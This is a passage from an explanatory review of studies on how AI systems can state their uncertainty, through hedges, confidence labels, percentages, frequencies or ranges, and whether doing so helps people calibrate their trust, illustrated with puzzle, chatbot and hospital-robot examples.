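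The effect also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an experiment in which bilingual people answered trivia questions in English and in another language. They relied on confidently worded answers 66 per cent of the time in English and 79 per cent in Japanese. To estimate the risk of overreliance, the researchers multiplied such rates by how often a model was confident and wrong. For GPT-4o, the estimated risk was 7.5 per cent in English and 11.7 per cent in Japanese. A developer who adjusted a model's hedges by testing them only in English could therefore misjudge their effect in other languages.

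*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* is the clearest test of whether hedges help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. It used a puzzle that a person and an AI system solve together. The person sees the target pattern and describes a piece, and the AI tries to pick it from 24 similar pieces that the person can't see. In the study, 210 people viewed recorded exchanges and said whether they would accept the AI's choice, which was right only 36 per cent of the time.

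| What participants saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

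With only the original message, people could not tell right choices from wrong ones. A precise description helped, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with the piece they wanted. The hedges on known errors helped further, and people then judged the choices about as well as those who could see the board. But these hedges appeared on about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones, and only an experimenter who already knows the answers can place them like that.

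When the researchers placed the hedges using the AI's own uncertainty, most of the benefit disappeared. Of the 42 hedged choices, 29 (69 per cent) were wrong, barely above the 64 per cent error rate for all choices. People accepted only 49 per cent of the right choices that had a hedge, compared with 87 per cent of the same choices without one. They also accepted slightly more of the errors that had no hedge, perhaps because its absence reassured them, although this difference could be due to chance. Overall, the results with these hedges were not reliably different from those with the description alone.

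The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it barely changed when the researchers added pieces that resembled the target, even though its errors rose sharply. The AI tended to settle on one wrong piece with nearly as much confidence as it had placed in the right one. Vague instructions, by contrast, made it much more uncertain. A user could therefore learn from its hedges that an instruction was unclear, but would get little warning when the AI mistook a similar piece for the target.

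Correcting the stated confidence didn't solve this problem. One measure gave an average confidence of 97 per cent for choices that were right 53 per cent of the time. The researchers rescaled it until the average matched the success rate. A randomly chosen right choice had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 64 per cent of the time before rescaling and 62 per cent afterwards. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

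Participants in the puzzle experiment judged recordings and could not ask the AI anything, but in ordinary use a hedge might prompt a useful question. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for such reactions in 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. When an answer contained uncertain wording, then relative to carrying on, users were 1.10 times as likely to ask for evidence or confirmation and 1.04 times as likely to dispute the answer. In technical help, the ratios were 1.08 for asking and 0.86 for disputing.

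These effects are small, and the hedges may not have caused them. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, which people would check anyway. The records don't show whether users left the chat to look up the answer, but they suggest that users seldom react visibly to a hedge. People can also respond to unstated signs of uncertainty, such as inconsistent answers. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) often asked follow-up questions when they noticed inconsistencies, but still ended up agreeing with ChatGPT on nine of the 13 questions it first answered wrongly.

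### Percentages, words, frequencies and ranges

The robot could display "70 per cent", "probably on time", "on time for 7 in 10 trips like this" or "60 to 80 per cent". Researchers have compared some of these formats directly, but not all four.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers had no indicator. Others had a label of high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a confidence figure of 85 or 30 per cent, icons for sources, or icons with a sentence, such as one urging the reader to double-check. Both high and low confidence appeared with correct and incorrect answers.

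People trusted answers with a simple label slightly more than answers with a percentage, by about 0.13 standard deviations. Neither format differed significantly from having no indicator. Across the formats that stated a confidence level, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers only slightly higher than that of low-confidence answers, at 3.77 out of 5 compared with 3.62. The gap would have been much larger if people had taken the figures of 85 and 30 per cent literally.

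Interviews with eight other people suggest why they might not have. Some took "85 per cent confident" to mean that the answer had an 85 per cent chance of being right. Others thought that 85 per cent of the answer was accurate, or that this much of it came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its work, so she would not need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. Most of the eight preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, although percentages produced the least trust in the experiment. That lower trust may not be a fault in the format, since "85 per cent" makes the chance of error explicit and "high confidence" does not.

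Words avoid this false precision, and people generally put them in the expected order. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned probabilities to 14 phrases such as "very likely", and on average the probabilities rose as the phrases became more confident. But according to Warren and colleagues, people differ widely in how they interpret phrases like "very confident". Two nurses with the same threshold of 0.86 might interpret "probably on time" so differently that only one sends the robot. If they saw "70 per cent" and took it as the chance of an on-time delivery, both would look for another way to get the antibiotic.

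A frequency makes clear what the number counts. "On time for 7 in 10 trips like this" can't refer to the battery level or to how much of an answer is accurate. The closest evidence on AI comes from Prabhudesai and colleagues, who displayed a program's estimates of house prices as dots, each standing for an equal share of the possible prices. Kim and colleagues report that this display made people slow down and think more analytically. Frequencies suit a robot that repeats similar trips better than they suit a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues point out that people can ask a language model anything, and nobody can reliably count how often a particular kind of question leads to harm.

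A range can show that the estimate itself is uncertain. If the robot has made only ten night deliveries, "70 per cent" is more precise than the evidence allows. But ranges seem to make people less confident. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Arshad and colleagues in which users' confidence rose when they saw uncertainty with known probabilities and fell when the probabilities were unknown. The hospital planners who saw a range in their scheduling software also became less confident, and many misread it. In the experiments on trust between people, ranges made participants respond less to differences in probability, which would weaken the robot's warning about night deliveries.

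### Whether stated uncertainty calibrates trust or only lowers it

The evidence supports two readings. The optimistic one is that people who know when a machine is unsure can adjust their trust to match. Kim and colleagues cite two studies that support this reading. Bansal and colleagues found that displaying an AI system's confidence helped people perform better at judging the sentiment of texts and answering questions. Radensky and colleagues varied the accuracy of the confidence that a music recommender expressed, and found that accurate confidence increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance.

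A pessimistic interpretation is that people trust a machine less whenever it admits doubt, whether or not the output deserves less trust. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answers reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. The hedges based on the puzzle-solving AI's own uncertainty had a similar drawback.

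Findings on warnings about the risks of health chatbots best fit the pessimistic reading. The risk cards that Zhou and colleagues tested lowered trust but did not, overall, make people more confident about when to rely on a language model. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how.

The cards described language models in general, so they couldn't single out bad answers, just as the warning on all 100 doses couldn't single out bad doses. They also came from researchers, so they couldn't make the chatbot seem candid, as the car's display of its own uncertainty could. Even so, they reduced people's preference for chatbots over ordinary web searches for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, though they had no detectable effect on that preference for emotional companionship. This suggests that a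 general warning can help people decide which tasks to use a chatbot for.

The accuracy of the hedges best explains why the results differ. In the puzzle experiment, only the placement of the hedges changed, not their wording, and hedges on known errors helped people much more than hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, and Warren and colleagues paired both high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers. These two studies show how people react to stated confidence, but they could not test whether accurate statements of confidence help people pick out errors.

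The effect of a hedge also depends on what people can rely on instead of the AI. The participants who looked up medical answers could consult other sources, while those in the study by Zhang and colleagues were weak on the same cases as the AI. An equally accurate hedge could therefore improve decisions in the first situation but not the second. Nearly half of the clinicians asked about AI prescribing wanted the system to withhold its recommendation for rare types of patient rather than just hedge. That would help most where a clinician knows something about such patients that the system does not.

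The two readings also depend on what researchers mean by calibration. People who saw only the original puzzle messages put the average chance that a choice was right at 78 per cent, when it was really 36. With hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, the average estimate fell to 62 per cent. Trust was then better calibrated in the sense that it was closer to the AI's real performance. It still lacked what Lee and See call "specificity", because it did not follow the difference between good and bad choices. A study that reports only average trust cannot settle the dispute, because a fall in trust is an improvement when people start out trusting the machine too much.

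Statements of confidence may matter less once people can see results. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust after participants learned whether the answer was right. Rechkemmer and Yin likewise found that a model's observed accuracy influenced people's acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did. Trust also fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, particularly when the answers were wrong. Part of this drop may have occurred because high confidence had already raised trust. People who ask a chatbot about a drug may never find out whether the answer was right, so its stated confidence could influence them for longer.

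A hospital can check its robot's estimates against delivery times before displaying them. If trips that the robot gives a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time are late no more often than trips it rates at 95 per cent, nurses who rely on the figures will walk to the pharmacy on the wrong evenings. Even if the estimates are accurate, nurses need to be able to act on a low one. A nurse who sees "70 per cent" at six o'clock, while the pharmacy counter is open, has time to collect the antibiotic herself. If she sees it at ten, when the counter is closed, she learns that her patient may miss a dose but has no better way to get it.
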